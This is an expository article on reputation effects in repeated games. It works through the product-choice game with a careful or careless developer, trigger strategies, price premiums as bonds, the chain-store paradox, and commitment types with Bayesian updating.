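# Reputation effects in repeated games with incomplete information about a developer's type

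## The question and the game used to study it

In game theory, a reputation is a link between what a player has done and what others expect that player to do next. Economists study reputations with repeated games, in which players face the same choice many times and can see what happened in earlier rounds. Much of the modern theory goes back to 1982, when David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that even a slight doubt about an opponent's type can change how a long game is played. One standard application is to firms that could save money by lowering quality.

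The question is what justifies expecting a developer that has been careful for years to be careful next year. "Developer" here means any firm that can make its product either with costly care or more cheaply without it. A record of care does not settle the question, because care costs money every year and the developer's reason for paying may no longer hold. Most people would still take the record as grounds to expect care, and they act accordingly. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) remark in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that shoppers are wary of a watch sold by a stranger on a subway platform and more at ease with a special deal from an established jeweller.

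A developer's audience is the people who must decide how far to rely on it, whether customers, the public or a regulator. Its track record is what the audience has observed of its past conduct or the results of that conduct, such as ten years without a recall. Its reputation is the expectation that the audience forms from that record, and this expectation can be mistaken. Two firms with identical records can have different reputations if, for example, customers believe that one of them had an inspector on the premises the whole time.

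A promise, by contrast, needs no record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes promising as voluntarily taking on an obligation to a particular person. Someone can have that obligation and still not act on it. Thomas Hobbes thought "the bonds of words" were too weak to restrain ambition and avarice unless people also feared some power that could make them keep their promises.

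### The product-choice game

Economists often study the developer's temptation with the product-choice game. In Mailath and Samuelson's version, a firm chooses between high and low effort while a customer chooses between a customised and a standardised product. Here the developer chooses between care (H) and carelessness (L), and the audience chooses between full reliance (c) and limited reliance (s). The payoffs are the same as theirs, with the developer's first in each cell.

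| | Full reliance (c) | Limited reliance (s) |
|---|---|---|
| **Care (H)** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Carelessness (L)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A maker of gas boilers would fit this game. The customer can rely on the boiler fully, by buying the expensive model and letting it run, or to a limited extent, by buying the basic model and paying for an alarm and a yearly inspection. With these precautions, the customer gets 2 instead of 3 if the boiler is sound, and 1 instead of 0 if it is not. The developer's payoff is 2 higher under full reliance than under limited reliance, whether or not it takes care in making the boiler. Taking care lowers its payoff by 1, whichever option the customer chooses.

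Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. This matters because the developer would take care if doing so won it full reliance. But *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (2016) notes that, in the same kind of game, consumers cannot observe the firm's effort before they choose.

In a single round, if the audience relies fully, the developer gets 3 from carelessness and 2 from care. If the audience relies only partly, the developer gets 1 from carelessness and 0 from care. Carelessness is better for the developer in both cases, so in game theory terms it is a dominant action.

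The audience's best choice depends on the probability p that it assigns to care. Full reliance gives it an average payoff of 3p, and limited reliance gives it 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The audience therefore relies fully only if p is above 1/2, meaning that it thinks care is more likely than not.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the only equilibrium of the one-round game, the developer is careless because carelessness is its dominant strategy, the audience foresees this and relies only partly, and each gets 1. Both would prefer care with full reliance, which would give the developer 2 and the audience 3. Mailath (2007) points out in *Reputation Effects* that only the developer needs a further reason to behave differently, because the audience is already willing to rely on a careful developer.

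With the payoffs in the table, the audience has no reason to believe a developer that promises to be careful. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for a statement about what the speaker will do, when making the statement does not itself affect payoffs. The statement is self-signaling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. The paper applies the tests to a prisoner's dilemma in which two partners choose how hard to work. A promise of high effort fails both tests in that game, as does a promise of care in this one. The promise of care is not self-signaling because full reliance raises a careless developer's payoff from 1 to 3 and a careful one's from 0 to 2, so both want it equally. It is not self-committing because, once the audience believes the promise and relies fully,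 breaking it yields 3 and keeping it yields only 2. Farrell and Rabin concede that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, so announcements may well have some effect in practice.

The outcome would be different if the developer could make a binding public commitment to an action before the audience chose. Care would bring full reliance and a payoff of 2 for the developer, and carelessness would bring limited reliance and a payoff of 1, so the developer would commit to care. Game theorists call 2 the Stackelberg payoff, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied games with a leader and a follower in the 1930s. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, define the corresponding strategy as the pure strategy to which the long-run player would most like to commit.

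The word "pure" excludes randomising, which would let the developer earn more. If the developer could commit to being careful slightly more than half the time, the audience would still rely fully, and the developer would earn just under 2.5, halfway between 2 and 3. It cannot earn exactly 2.5 because at one half the audience is indifferent, and the definition then counts the reply that is worse for the developer. The developer's best commitment is therefore to be careless almost half the time, which would lower the audience's payoff from 3 to about 1.5. Unless stated otherwise, the Stackelberg payoff below is the pure one, 2.

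### Repeating the game

Now let the developer play this game in every period without end. The one-period game becomes the stage game of a repeated game, and the developer has to weigh money now against money later. Its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. If its payoffs in successive periods are u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, its discounted average payoff is

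(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

The factor (1 − δ) puts the discounted average on the same scale as the payoffs in the table, so a developer that earns 2 in every period has a discounted average of 2, whatever its δ.

A small calculation shows how patience matters. Suppose an audience needs five periods of care before it relies fully on the developer, and the developer stays careful ever after. The developer earns 0 in each of the first five periods and 2 in each later one, for a discounted average of 2δ⁵. At δ = 0.8 that is about 0.66, which is worse than the 1 it could earn by never taking care. At δ = 0.95 it is about 1.55, and the break-even point is near δ = 0.87. Mailath and Samuelson describe the intuition in these terms, as an investment for which the firm gives something up early on and which may be worth it if the firm is patient enough. The calculation assumes that the audience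 responds this way, and explaining why it would is harder.

The audience sees the developer's past actions under perfect monitoring, but only noisy signals of them under imperfect monitoring. Mailath gives the example of a restaurant, where diners do not see the effort in the kitchen but know whether the meal was good, and effort makes a good meal more likely. With one set of numbers that Mailath and Samuelson use, a good result has probability 2/3 if the developer is careful and 1/3 if it is careless, so a careful developer can have bad results and a careless one can have a series of mostly good ones. Even under perfect monitoring, the audience must choose before it sees whether the developer is careful in the current period.

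A history is the list of everything a player has observed up to a given date. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history. The number of histories grows quickly. If the audience sees only whether the developer took care in each period, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten periods. The definition of Nash equilibrium stays the same. The developer's strategy must give it the highest discounted average payoff against the audience's strategy, and the audience's choice must be its best one after every history that can arise under these strategies.

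The simplest models treat the audience as a series of short-lived players. A new customer arrives each period, knows the record, buys once and cares only about that purchase. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, notes that a single very impatient player would work equally well. This assumption is useful because it reduces the audience's decision in every period to the test already derived, which is whether care is more likely than not.

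That test can fail when the audience is long-lived. Mailath and Samuelson explain that a player with a future may feel sure that the developer will keep taking care, yet not rely on it fully for fear that doing so will lead to worse treatment later. A customer who buys once may be just as unsure about the later consequences, but will not be there to suffer them. The simplification suits shoppers much better than it suits a regulator, who deals with the same firm for decades.

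Suppose everyone knows that the developer's payoffs are those in the table. After ten years of unbroken care, the remaining game is identical to the one that began on the first day, with the same actions, payoffs and endless future. Mailath and Samuelson conclude that, however often a firm has taken care, standard theory gives its customers no reason to think care more likely now than at the beginning. Carelessness with limited reliance in every period is one Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If the audience will rely only partly whatever the record, taking care lowers the developer's payoff by 1 each period and brings no later gain.

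### Types and Bayes' rule

The argument in the last paragraph depends on everyone knowing the developer's payoffs. Suppose instead that the audience is unsure of the developer's type, a characteristic that governs how the developer behaves and that only the developer knows. The developer might be a normal type, which takes care only when doing so raises its payoff, or a type that always takes care whatever the incentives, perhaps because its production process allows no cheaper method.

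Bayes' rule describes how the audience should revise its probabilities after a new observation. The new probability of a type is the old one, multiplied by how likely that type was to produce the observation and divided by how likely the observation was overall. A type that is certain to take care produces an observation of care with probability 1, so Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, from a course at MIT, writes the new probability of that type as the old probability divided by the probability the audience had given to care.

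Suppose the audience starts with a probability of 0.2 that the developer is the always-careful type, and thinks that any other developer takes care a quarter of the time. The overall probability of care is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.4, which is below one half, so the audience relies only partly. If it then observes care, the probability of the always-careful type rises to 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. The probability of care next period becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.625, so the audience now relies fully. If it had observed carelessness instead, the probability of the always-careful type would have fallen to zero.

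Noise weakens these effects. If the audience sees only results, with the probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 from above, one good result raises the probability of the always-careful type from 0.2 to about 0.29. The expected chance of care is then about 0.46, and the audience still holds back. A second good result would raise that chance above one half. A bad first result lowers the probability of the always-careful type to 0.125, but later good results can raise it again.

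The figure of a quarter affects how much the audience learns. If the audience had believed that every developer always takes care, the overall probability of care would have been 1, and dividing 0.2 by 1 leaves 0.2. The types would be pooling, which means behaving alike, and the audience would learn nothing about the developer's type from its conduct. The more the audience expects the types to separate, or behave differently, the more it learns from a year of care. The quarter was an assumption in the example, but in an equilibrium it has to match what a normal developer would do in its own interest.

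Economists have given two answers to the opening question and used the word "reputation" for both. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, distinguishes them by whether people expect an agent "to do something" or believe an agent "to be something".

When the audience knows the developer's motives, past care supports an expectation of future care only if the players' strategies link the two, for example because the audience would stop relying on the developer after a lapse. This is called an equilibrium reputation. In a type-based reputation, the audience is uncertain about the developer's type, so it treats past care as evidence about that type and uses Bayes' rule to form an expectation about what the developer will do next.

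## Reputation as an equilibrium when motives are known

An equilibrium reputation persists if the audience's response to the developer's record makes taking care worthwhile. The developer then takes care, and the audience is right to expect it. Economists describe this as maintaining a reputation, and describe a lapse as losing one. Mailath notes that this language is only an interpretation of the strategies and adds nothing to the formal analysis.

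### Trigger strategies

The simplest strategies of this kind are trigger strategies, in which a single event permanently changes how the players behave. In the product-choice game, the developer takes care and the audience relies on it fully until the developer's first lapse. After that, the developer is always careless and the audience relies on it only partly. For now, monitoring is perfect, so everyone sees a lapse as soon as it happens.

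A developer that always takes care earns 2 each period. If it lapses, it earns 3 in that period and 1 in every later one, for a discounted average of 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ. Care is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. By lapsing, the developer gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later period, and at δ = 1/2 the gain equals the discounted loss.

The threat behind this is credible because, after a lapse, both sides play the equilibrium of the one-round game forever. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including those that should never arise.

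Slow detection makes care harder to sustain. If the audience learns of carelessness only after five periods, the developer can earn 3 in each of those periods before its payoff drops to 1. Care then requires δ⁵ ≥ 1/2, or δ of at least about 0.87.

### One record, many equilibria

The equilibrium of permanent carelessness from the previous section is also subgame-perfect, whatever the value of δ. Many other equilibria lie between these two. For example, the developer might take care only in alternate periods, while the audience relies fully in those periods and partly in the others. If the developer misses a turn, permanent carelessness follows. At δ = 0.9 this is an equilibrium and gives the developer a payoff of about 1.53. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, state the general result for this game, known as a folk theorem, that a sufficiently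 patient developer can earn any payoff from 1 to 2 in some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Every equilibrium gives the developer at least 1, because it can always be careless and collect at least 1 each period. The upper limit is 2. The audience relies fully only if it thinks care is likely, so in any period when it does, care must be among the developer's best choices, and care never yields more than 2. The developer therefore cannot get the 2.5 that it could approach with a binding commitment to randomise.

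Because there are so many equilibria, a record of care can even be a reason to expect carelessness. Suppose the developer takes care for ten years, is careless for the next ten, and then repeats the cycle. Customers rely on it fully in the careful decades and partly in the others. If the developer ever lapses in a careful decade, it is careless from then on, and customers expect this. At δ = 0.95 this is also an equilibrium, because even in the last careful year the developer prefers continuing the cycle to lapsing. In year eleven, customers correctly expect carelessness after seeing ten years of unbroken care.

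This is possible because, at every point, the remaining game is identical to the original, a property economists call recursive structure. Any equilibrium the players could have started with is still available after ten years of care or ten years of neglect. So when motives are known, past care is unlinked to future care, in the sense that the developer's payoffs and record are compatible with either care or carelessness from now on.

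That claim is consistent with conduct depending on the record within a given equilibrium. Under trigger strategies, next year's conduct depends only on the record, and customers who know that everyone is following these strategies should be certain that a developer with a clean record will take care. But they should have been equally certain on the first day, so ten clean years have not changed their expectation. An outsider who does not know which equilibrium the players are in can learn a little more, because ten years of care rule out permanent carelessness, though not the ten-year cycle.

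The theory also does not easily explain why trust grows gradually. In the previous section's calculation, the audience waited for five periods of care before relying fully on the developer. But if customers who buy only once know that the developer is taking care in those periods, they do best to rely on it immediately.

### Profits as a bond

In the product-choice game, full reliance is worth 2 more to the developer than limited reliance, but the table does not show why. Two papers from the early 1980s traced the difference to the price. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied firms that promise a quality buyers cannot check before purchase. They assumed that no court enforces the promise, that managers place no value on honesty, and that buyers tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all its high-quality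 sales from the next period on.

Even perfect communication among buyers is not enough to keep a firm honest. Ordinary competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so an honest firm has no future profit to lose. It would earn more by making the cheapest version, selling it once at the price of the promised quality and leaving. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality. A firm keeps its promise only if the price is far enough above cost that the profits on future sales are worth more than the gain from cheating once. Klein and Leffler call this margin a kind of "protection money" that consumers pay. They credit the idea to Adam Smith, who remarked in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned high wages because they were entrusted with precious metals.

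Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, argued that the premium also repays a firm for building its reputation in the first place. The size of the premium comes from a comparison that Shapiro had made in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), the working-paper version. Let c(q) be the cost of a product of quality q, c(q₀) the cost of the minimum quality and r the interest rate per period. The price must be

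p(q) = c(q) + r(c(q) − c(q₀)).

Suppose a boiler costs £1,000 to make safely and £600 to make to the minimum standard, the interest rate is 10% a year, and the maker sells one boiler a year. The formula gives a price of £1,040. The maker can cheat once and earn £440, or make safe boilers and earn £40 this year and every year after, which also has a present value of £440. A newcomer has to sell its first safe boiler at £600 because buyers don't know it yet. It loses £400 on that sale, and the later premiums of £40 a year are worth exactly that, so new firms have no incentive to enter.

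The premium grows when lapses are hard to see. If buyers take five years to learn the quality of a boiler, the price rises to about £1,244. If they discover a year's true quality only one time in five, it rises to £1,200. Shapiro's example of something difficult to detect even after purchase is a safety feature. A stricter legal minimum lowers the premium, because it reduces what a firm can save by cheating. If the law banned boilers that cost less than £800 to make, a premium of £20 would be enough.

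Klein and Leffler also argue that competitors do not undercut a price that includes such a margin because buyers would read a lower price as a sign of low quality. Firms compete instead by spending money on things that would be worthless to them if they lost their customers, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one particular shop. In equilibrium, this spending uses up the excess profit and acts as collateral that the firm forfeits if it cheats. On this account, heavy advertising is informative even when it has no content, because it shows that the firm has a lot to lose.

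In these models, the audience can check whether the developer still has future profits to lose from a lapse, as well as the developer's record. A firm with thirty clean years but no future sales to protect has no reason in either model to keep taking care. But both models take the audience's reaction as given. Klein and Leffler assume that customers leave a firm that cheats, and Shapiro's basic model assumes that they expect this period's quality to equal last period's. Those expectations are correct in equilibrium, but so would be the belief that every boiler is of minimum quality, since buyers would then pay £600 and nobody would make a better one.

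### A known last period

The argument so far requires that the game have no known last period. If everyone knows that the developer will close after 20 periods, it will be careless in the 20th, because no later period remains in which a lapse could hurt it. The audience will therefore rely on it only partly in that period, whatever has happened before. So a lapse in the 19th period has no later consequences either, and the same reasoning applies to the 18th and so on back to the first. Mailath and Samuelson confirm that a finite version of the product-choice game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, with carelessness in every period.

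The best-known example of this unravelling is the chain-store paradox, which Reinhard Selten described in the 1970s. A chain store faces a possible competitor in each of a series of towns in turn. In the payoffs that Samuelson (2012) uses in *Reputations*, a set of lecture slides, the chain earns 5 in a town if the competitor stays out, 2 if the competitor enters and they share the market, and −1 if the competitor enters and the chain starts a price war. Starting a price war instead of sharing the market lowers the chain's payoff by 3, and deterring a later competitor raises it by 3. The chain will not fight in the last town, so backward induction leads to entry in every town and no price wars. This seems paradoxical because, with many towns to come, fighting the first entrant looks like an obvious investment.

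Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, did not take this as a prediction. He called the gap between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning "disturbing" and suspected that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the players rational but added a small doubt about the chain's payoffs. Their model is an early case of type-based reputation.

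Even without such a doubt, the unravelling depends on the one-round game having a single equilibrium and on the final date being known. Mailath points out that when a one-round game has equilibria with different payoffs, players can use the better one late in the game to reward earlier good conduct. Klein and Leffler argue that a price premium may still keep quality up if consumers know that firms eventually close but not by what date a particular firm will be gone. In the product-choice game, a developer with a δ of 0.95 and a one in ten chance of closing after each period behaves as though its δ were 0.855, still well above one half. The mechanism is more likely to fail when the end becomes predictable, for example when a company announces that it is leaving a market.

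### Noisy results

Now suppose the audience sees only results, which are good with probability p after care and with a lower probability q after carelessness. The audience cannot excuse a careful developer's occasional bad result, because a careless developer would then go unpunished too. In equilibrium, the audience therefore sometimes punishes a developer that was careful.

Let V be the most that the developer can earn in any equilibrium, and suppose that this equilibrium begins with full reliance. Write G for its average payoff from the next period on after a good result, and B for the same after a bad one. Carelessness saves 1 now and makes a good result less likely by p − q. Care is worthwhile only if

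δ(p − q)(G − B) ≥ 1 − δ.

The best equilibrium for the developer uses the smallest penalty that meets this condition, and it sets G equal to V, the highest payoff available. The developer earns 2 now and V later, except that with probability 1 − p it suffers the penalty. This gives

V = 2(1 − δ) + δV − (1 − δ)(1 − p)/(p − q),

and therefore

V = 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q).

Mailath gives this ceiling for the game. With the probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 used earlier, (1 − p)/(p − q) equals 1, so V is 1, and the developer can do no better than it would with no reputation. Mailath and Samuelson report that carelessness in every period is the only equilibrium outcome in this case.

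Care costs 1 and lowers the chance of a bad result from two thirds to one third, so the penalty for a bad result must have a present value of 3. A careful developer still has a bad result one time in three, so it expects to lose 1 per period. That loss cancels its entire gain from care with full reliance over carelessness with limited reliance. The discount factor does not appear in the formula, so greater patience does not raise the ceiling, but better information does. If a good result has probability 0.9 after care and 0.2 after carelessness, the ceiling is about 1.86.

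Cripps and colleagues describe a simple way to reach the ceiling when results are this informative. The developer takes care with probability one half in every period, whatever its record. This makes the audience indifferent between full and limited reliance, so it can rely fully after every good result and less often after a bad one. With δ = 0.9 and the same probabilities, relying fully about 21% of the time after a bad result makes the developer indifferent about taking care. The latest result strongly affects how far the audience relies on the developer, even though it doesn't change the chance of care. The audience averages 1.5, exactly what it would get from limited reliance in every period.

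The ceiling depends on a short-lived audience, which cannot be induced to accept a worse deal now in return for a better one later. It also requires the audience to be certain of the developer's motives. Under the same noise, a patient developer can secure a payoff of nearly 2 if the audience thinks it might be an always-careful type.

### Corporate culture

If good and bad equilibria both exist, something outside the payoffs has to determine which one people play. The usual candidate is Thomas Schelling's focal point, an equilibrium that people choose because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson ranks this among the most important ideas in social theory and uses it to explain the foundations of political institutions.

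Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, applied the idea to firms. His main case, as Itoh (2016) summarises it in *A Retrospective*, is an employee who must trust an employer to act fairly in situations that no contract could list in advance. A trigger strategy is of little use there unless both sides agree on what counts as a breach. Kreps's answer is that a firm adopts a few broad principles and applies them even to cases nobody foresaw. These principles, and the means of communicating them, are its corporate culture, which covers "how things are done, and how they are meant to be done". A boiler maker's principle, for example, might be that nothing leaves the factory until an engineer has signed for it. Customers could then recognise a lapse even in a kind of boiler that did not exist when they began to trust the firm.

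In Kreps's theory the reputation belongs to the firm's name, so the people in charge can change as long as each has a stake in it. This might work in the product-choice game if each owner runs the firm for one period and then sells the name. A name with a clean record lets its owner earn 2 instead of 1, so a buyer who can resell it next period will pay up to 1/(1 − δ). A careless owner gains 1 but has nothing to sell. Taking care is therefore worthwhile if the resale price, discounted by one period, is at least 1, which again requires δ ≥ 1/2. A series of owners can thus sustain the same reputation as one who runs the firm forever, provided that buyers of the name can see its record.

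One can object that this defence assumes the link it is supposed to explain. If culture is a shared expectation that the firm will take care, it cannot explain why people expect care. A more durable culture, such as a workforce that would refuse to skip an inspection, does give a reason to expect care next year, but then the audience is learning what kind of firm it faces, and the reputation has become type-based. A defender can reply that precedent alone often settles which equilibrium people play, as it does with driving on the left or the right, and that a long record of care is a very visible precedent. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about psychology and needs evidence from outside the model, including evidence on how well a precedent survives new management or a new product. Kreps's account also has to deal with the unforeseen, and he conceded that economists did not yet have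 the tools to do so.

The prospect of forgiveness can also undermine trigger strategies. After a lapse, these strategies give the developer and the audience 1 each in every period, while a return to care with full reliance would give them 2 and 3, so both would gain from starting over. Because the game is recursive, the good equilibrium is as attractive after a lapse as it was at the start. But if the developer expects immediate forgiveness, it loses nothing by lapsing and has no reason to take care.

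The audience can deter lapses without punishing them forever. If it relies only partly for a fixed number of periods after a lapse and then starts afresh, one period is too short for any δ below 1, two are enough when δ is at least about 0.62, and three when it is at least about 0.54. But even two periods are hard to sustain when both sides would rather stop at once. Separate customers who each buy once are fairly unlikely to stop early, because one who relies fully on a developer that everyone expects to be careless gets 0 instead of 1, and they can't easily change their minds together. A regulator that deals with the same firm for decades can meet its managers and agree to end the punishment early, so it may do better with a penalty that it has no wish to cut short, such as a fine.

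## Reputation as a belief about an unknown type

Type-based reputation starts from doubt about the developer's motives. Mailath and Samuelson call this the adverse selection approach, a term from insurance, where the seller cannot tell good risks from bad ones. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, define a player's reputation as others' beliefs about its unknown characteristics, which they use to predict its behaviour. In the simplest models, reputation is the probability that the audience gives to one particular type.

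The normal type has the payoffs in the product-choice table. A commitment type follows a fixed rule whatever the payoffs. The always-careful type is one example, and "the commitment type" below refers to it unless stated otherwise. An inept type is careless in every period because it cannot or will not take care. Modellers usually make the normal type by far the most likely, so that the game differs only slightly from one in which everyone knows the developer's payoffs.

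That slight difference is enough to rule out permanent carelessness as an equilibrium. Suppose customers think there is a small chance that the developer is the commitment type, and expect a normal developer to be careless every year. A single year of care would then convince them that the developer was the commitment type, and they would rely on it fully the next year. A normal developer could exploit this by taking care once, which lowers its payoff by 1, and being careless the following year under full reliance, which earns it 3 instead of 1. If δ is above 1/2, the later gain of 2 outweighs the earlier loss, so the normal developer would not behave as customers expected.

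The commitment type takes care whatever others expect. So in every equilibrium, a lapse shows that the developer is not that type, and a year of care never lowers the probability that it is. The audience's beliefs carry information from one period to the next, which could not happen in the game with known motives because of its recursive structure.

An inept type alone does not have this effect. Mailath notes that equilibria hardly change if the only alternative to the normal type is an always careless one. In a game with a known end, for example, both types would be careless in the last period, so nothing the developer did earlier could earn it reliance in that period, and care would unravel as before. Inept types matter more in models where a competent developer wants to show that it is not one of them.

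### The papers of 1982

Three papers in a single issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* established the approach. Two of them took up Selten's chain-store paradox. Kreps and Wilson assumed a small probability that the chain benefits from price wars. In their main numerical case, competitors who put that probability at one in a thousand stay out as long as more than ten towns remain. A chain with ordinary payoffs would fight any competitor that entered during this time, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it did not benefit from price wars.

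Milgrom and Roberts modeled a different doubt. Their competitors think there is a small chance that they have misunderstood the chain and that it might follow a simple rule, such as fighting every entrant. Milgrom and Roberts then calculated how many competitors could ever enter against a chain that always fought. In one example, each competitor can earn at least three quarters as much by staying out as by entering without a fight. However many towns there are, at most 4 competitors enter if the chance of the fighting rule is about one in a thousand, and at most 14 if it is about one in a billion.

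*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) tries to explain why people in experiments cooperate for a while even when they know how many rounds they will play. Its commitment type plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its opponent's previous move. The paper proves an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects. The limit depends on the probability of the tit-for-tat type but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate nearly all the time.

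### A worked example with a known end

Kreps and Wilson note that their result carries over to games in which both sides move simultaneously and the costly action is dominated, as care is in the product-choice game. Suppose the developer plays that game for a known number of periods under perfect monitoring, with δ above 1/2. Let n be the number of periods left, including the current one, and let μ be the probability that the audience currently assigns to the commitment type.

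After a lapse, everyone knows that the developer is normal. The unravelling argument then applies, so the developer earns 1 in every remaining period. We still have to work out what happens while the record is clean.

In the last period, the normal type is careless, so the chance that the developer takes care is μ. The audience relies fully if μ is above 1/2.

With two periods left, taking care lowers the normal type's current payoff by 1. If this leads to full reliance in the last period, the normal type can then be careless and earn 3 instead of 1, a gain worth 2δ today, which is more than 1. If μ is already above 1/2, a clean record is enough to secure full reliance, so the normal type takes care with certainty.

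If μ is below 1/2, the normal type cannot take care with certainty. The audience would then expect care from both types and learn nothing from it, so μ would stay below 1/2 and the developer would get no reward. The normal type also cannot be careless with certainty, because care would then prove that the developer was the commitment type and would win the reward. The normal type therefore has to randomise. It will do so only if care leaves the audience undecided about the last period, so care must raise μ to exactly 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is μ divided by the overall chance of care, so the overall chance of care must be 2μ. The audience therefore relies fully with two periods left if 2μ is above 1/2, that is, if μ is above 1/4.

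The same steps work for any number of periods, because a developer that enters the next period with full reliance can always lapse then and gain 2. With n periods left, the normal type takes care for certain if

μ > (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹.

If μ is lower than that, the normal type randomises so that care raises μ to exactly (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. The overall chance of care is then 2ⁿ⁻¹μ, and the audience relies fully if this is above 1/2, which is the condition

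μ > (1/2)ⁿ.

When the audience is undecided, it relies fully with probability 1/(2δ), which is about 56% at δ = 0.9. The expected reward for care then equals its cost, so the normal type is willing to randomise.

Now suppose the audience initially assigns a 2% probability to the commitment type. The table shows what happens as long as the developer's record stays clean.

| Periods left | Probability of commitment type | Normal type's chance of care | Overall chance of care | Audience |
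|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 2% | 100% | 100% | Relies fully |
| 6 | 2% | 63% | 64% | Relies fully |
| 5 | 3.1% | 48% | 50% | Undecided |
| 4 | 6.3% | 47% | 50% | Undecided |
| 3 | 12.5% | 43% | 50% | Undecided |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% | Undecided |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | Undecided |

The normal type always takes care while seven or more periods remain, and then randomises. It reaches the last period with a clean record only about one time in fifty, and if it does, it is careless in that period.

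In the 20-period game, a developer whose motives are known is careless throughout and earns 1 per period. If customers instead think there is a 2% chance that the developer is not the normal type, and δ is 0.95, the normal type earns a discounted average of about 1.87. Customers also gain, getting 3 instead of 1 in each of the first fourteen periods, even though the developer is almost certainly a normal type that would be careless if it could get away with it.

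A much smaller initial probability of a commitment type would have nearly the same effect in a long game, because each halving adds only one period to the phase in which care is uncertain. If the audience put that probability at one in a million, the normal type would still certainly take care while 21 or more periods remained. The argument also determines what both sides do at every step, so the equilibrium is unique unless the initial probability exactly equals one of the thresholds.

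### What a clean record reveals

In the 20-period game, both types take care for the first fourteen years, which reveals nothing about the developer's type, so the audience still gives the commitment type a probability of 2% afterwards. The audience is nevertheless right to rely fully on the developer during those years, because it knows that either type will take care.

Wolitzky (2024) makes the same distinction in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*. A long run of good conduct eventually convinces the audience that the conduct will continue, but not necessarily that the developer is committed to it. Customers decide how much to rely on the developer based on how likely it is to take care this year, so its type matters to them mainly when circumstances change.

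Suppose the developer unexpectedly announces, after the fourteen clean years, that it will close in three years. The audience still assigns the commitment type a 2% probability, far below the 12.5% that full reliance requires with three periods left. The overall chance of care falls from 100% to 8%, and customers rely on the developer only partly from then on. The record has not changed, but it supported a forecast of care only while a normal developer had reason to imitate the commitment type.

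If the game runs its full length instead, taking care in all five periods before the last raises the probability that the developer is the commitment type from 2% to 50%, because a normal developer would probably have lapsed in at least one of them. Someone who wants to learn a developer's type from its record should therefore give most weight to the times when a normal developer would have been tempted to lapse, and should ask whether the developer thought it would lose future customers by lapsing.

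When the developer is impatient, with δ below 1/2, the later reward for care never outweighs the immediate gain from carelessness. The normal type is therefore careless from the first year, and the types separate completely. One year of care proves that the developer is the commitment type. During that first year, however, the audience expects care with a probability of only 2% and relies on the developer only partly.

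### Are commitment types an invention?

An obvious objection is that the modeller puts the desired behaviour into the model by assuming a type that behaves that way. Kreps and Wilson anticipated the complaint that they had "loaded the deck". They also suspected that a clever choice of the small doubt could produce any desired result, and thought that game theory could not help with the choice.

Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published a theorem in 1986 about games between long-lived players. As Wolitzky presents it, for almost any set of payoffs that is better for every player than the one-round equilibrium, there is a commitment type that produces roughly those payoffs in a long enough game, however improbable that type is. The commitment type's rule also matters in the product-choice game. If the only commitment type customers considered possible took care in alternate years, a patient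 normal developer would imitate that rule until near the end, and customers would fully rely on the developer only every other year.

One reply is that a commitment type is just a developer with unusual payoffs. Mailath and Samuelson give such a type a payoff of 1 whenever it takes the action it is committed to and 0 otherwise, whatever the audience does. A boiler maker might be such a type if its founder would rather close the firm than sell an unsafe boiler. Kreps and Wilson similarly allow for a chain store whose owner enjoys being tough.

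Even if care is the cheaper option and a developer prefers it, the developer might avoid it to win customers' reliance if they perversely took care as a bad sign. Kreps and Wilson describe a similar equilibrium in the chain-store game, in which a chain that likes to fight holds back because fighting would make it look weak. They exclude it by requiring that a history with more fighting never makes the chain look less tough.

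Milgrom and Roberts offer less personal explanations. A firm may have bound itself in advance to a course of action, or it may be playing a larger game that the audience sees only in part. For instance, a boiler maker that also builds reactors might have an inspection rule that makes no sense for boilers alone. They add that firms consist of many people with their own preferences and information, so there is no compelling reason to expect a firm's decisions to maximise any single objective. The commitment type could then be a firm whose engineers have a veto that the sales department cannot override.

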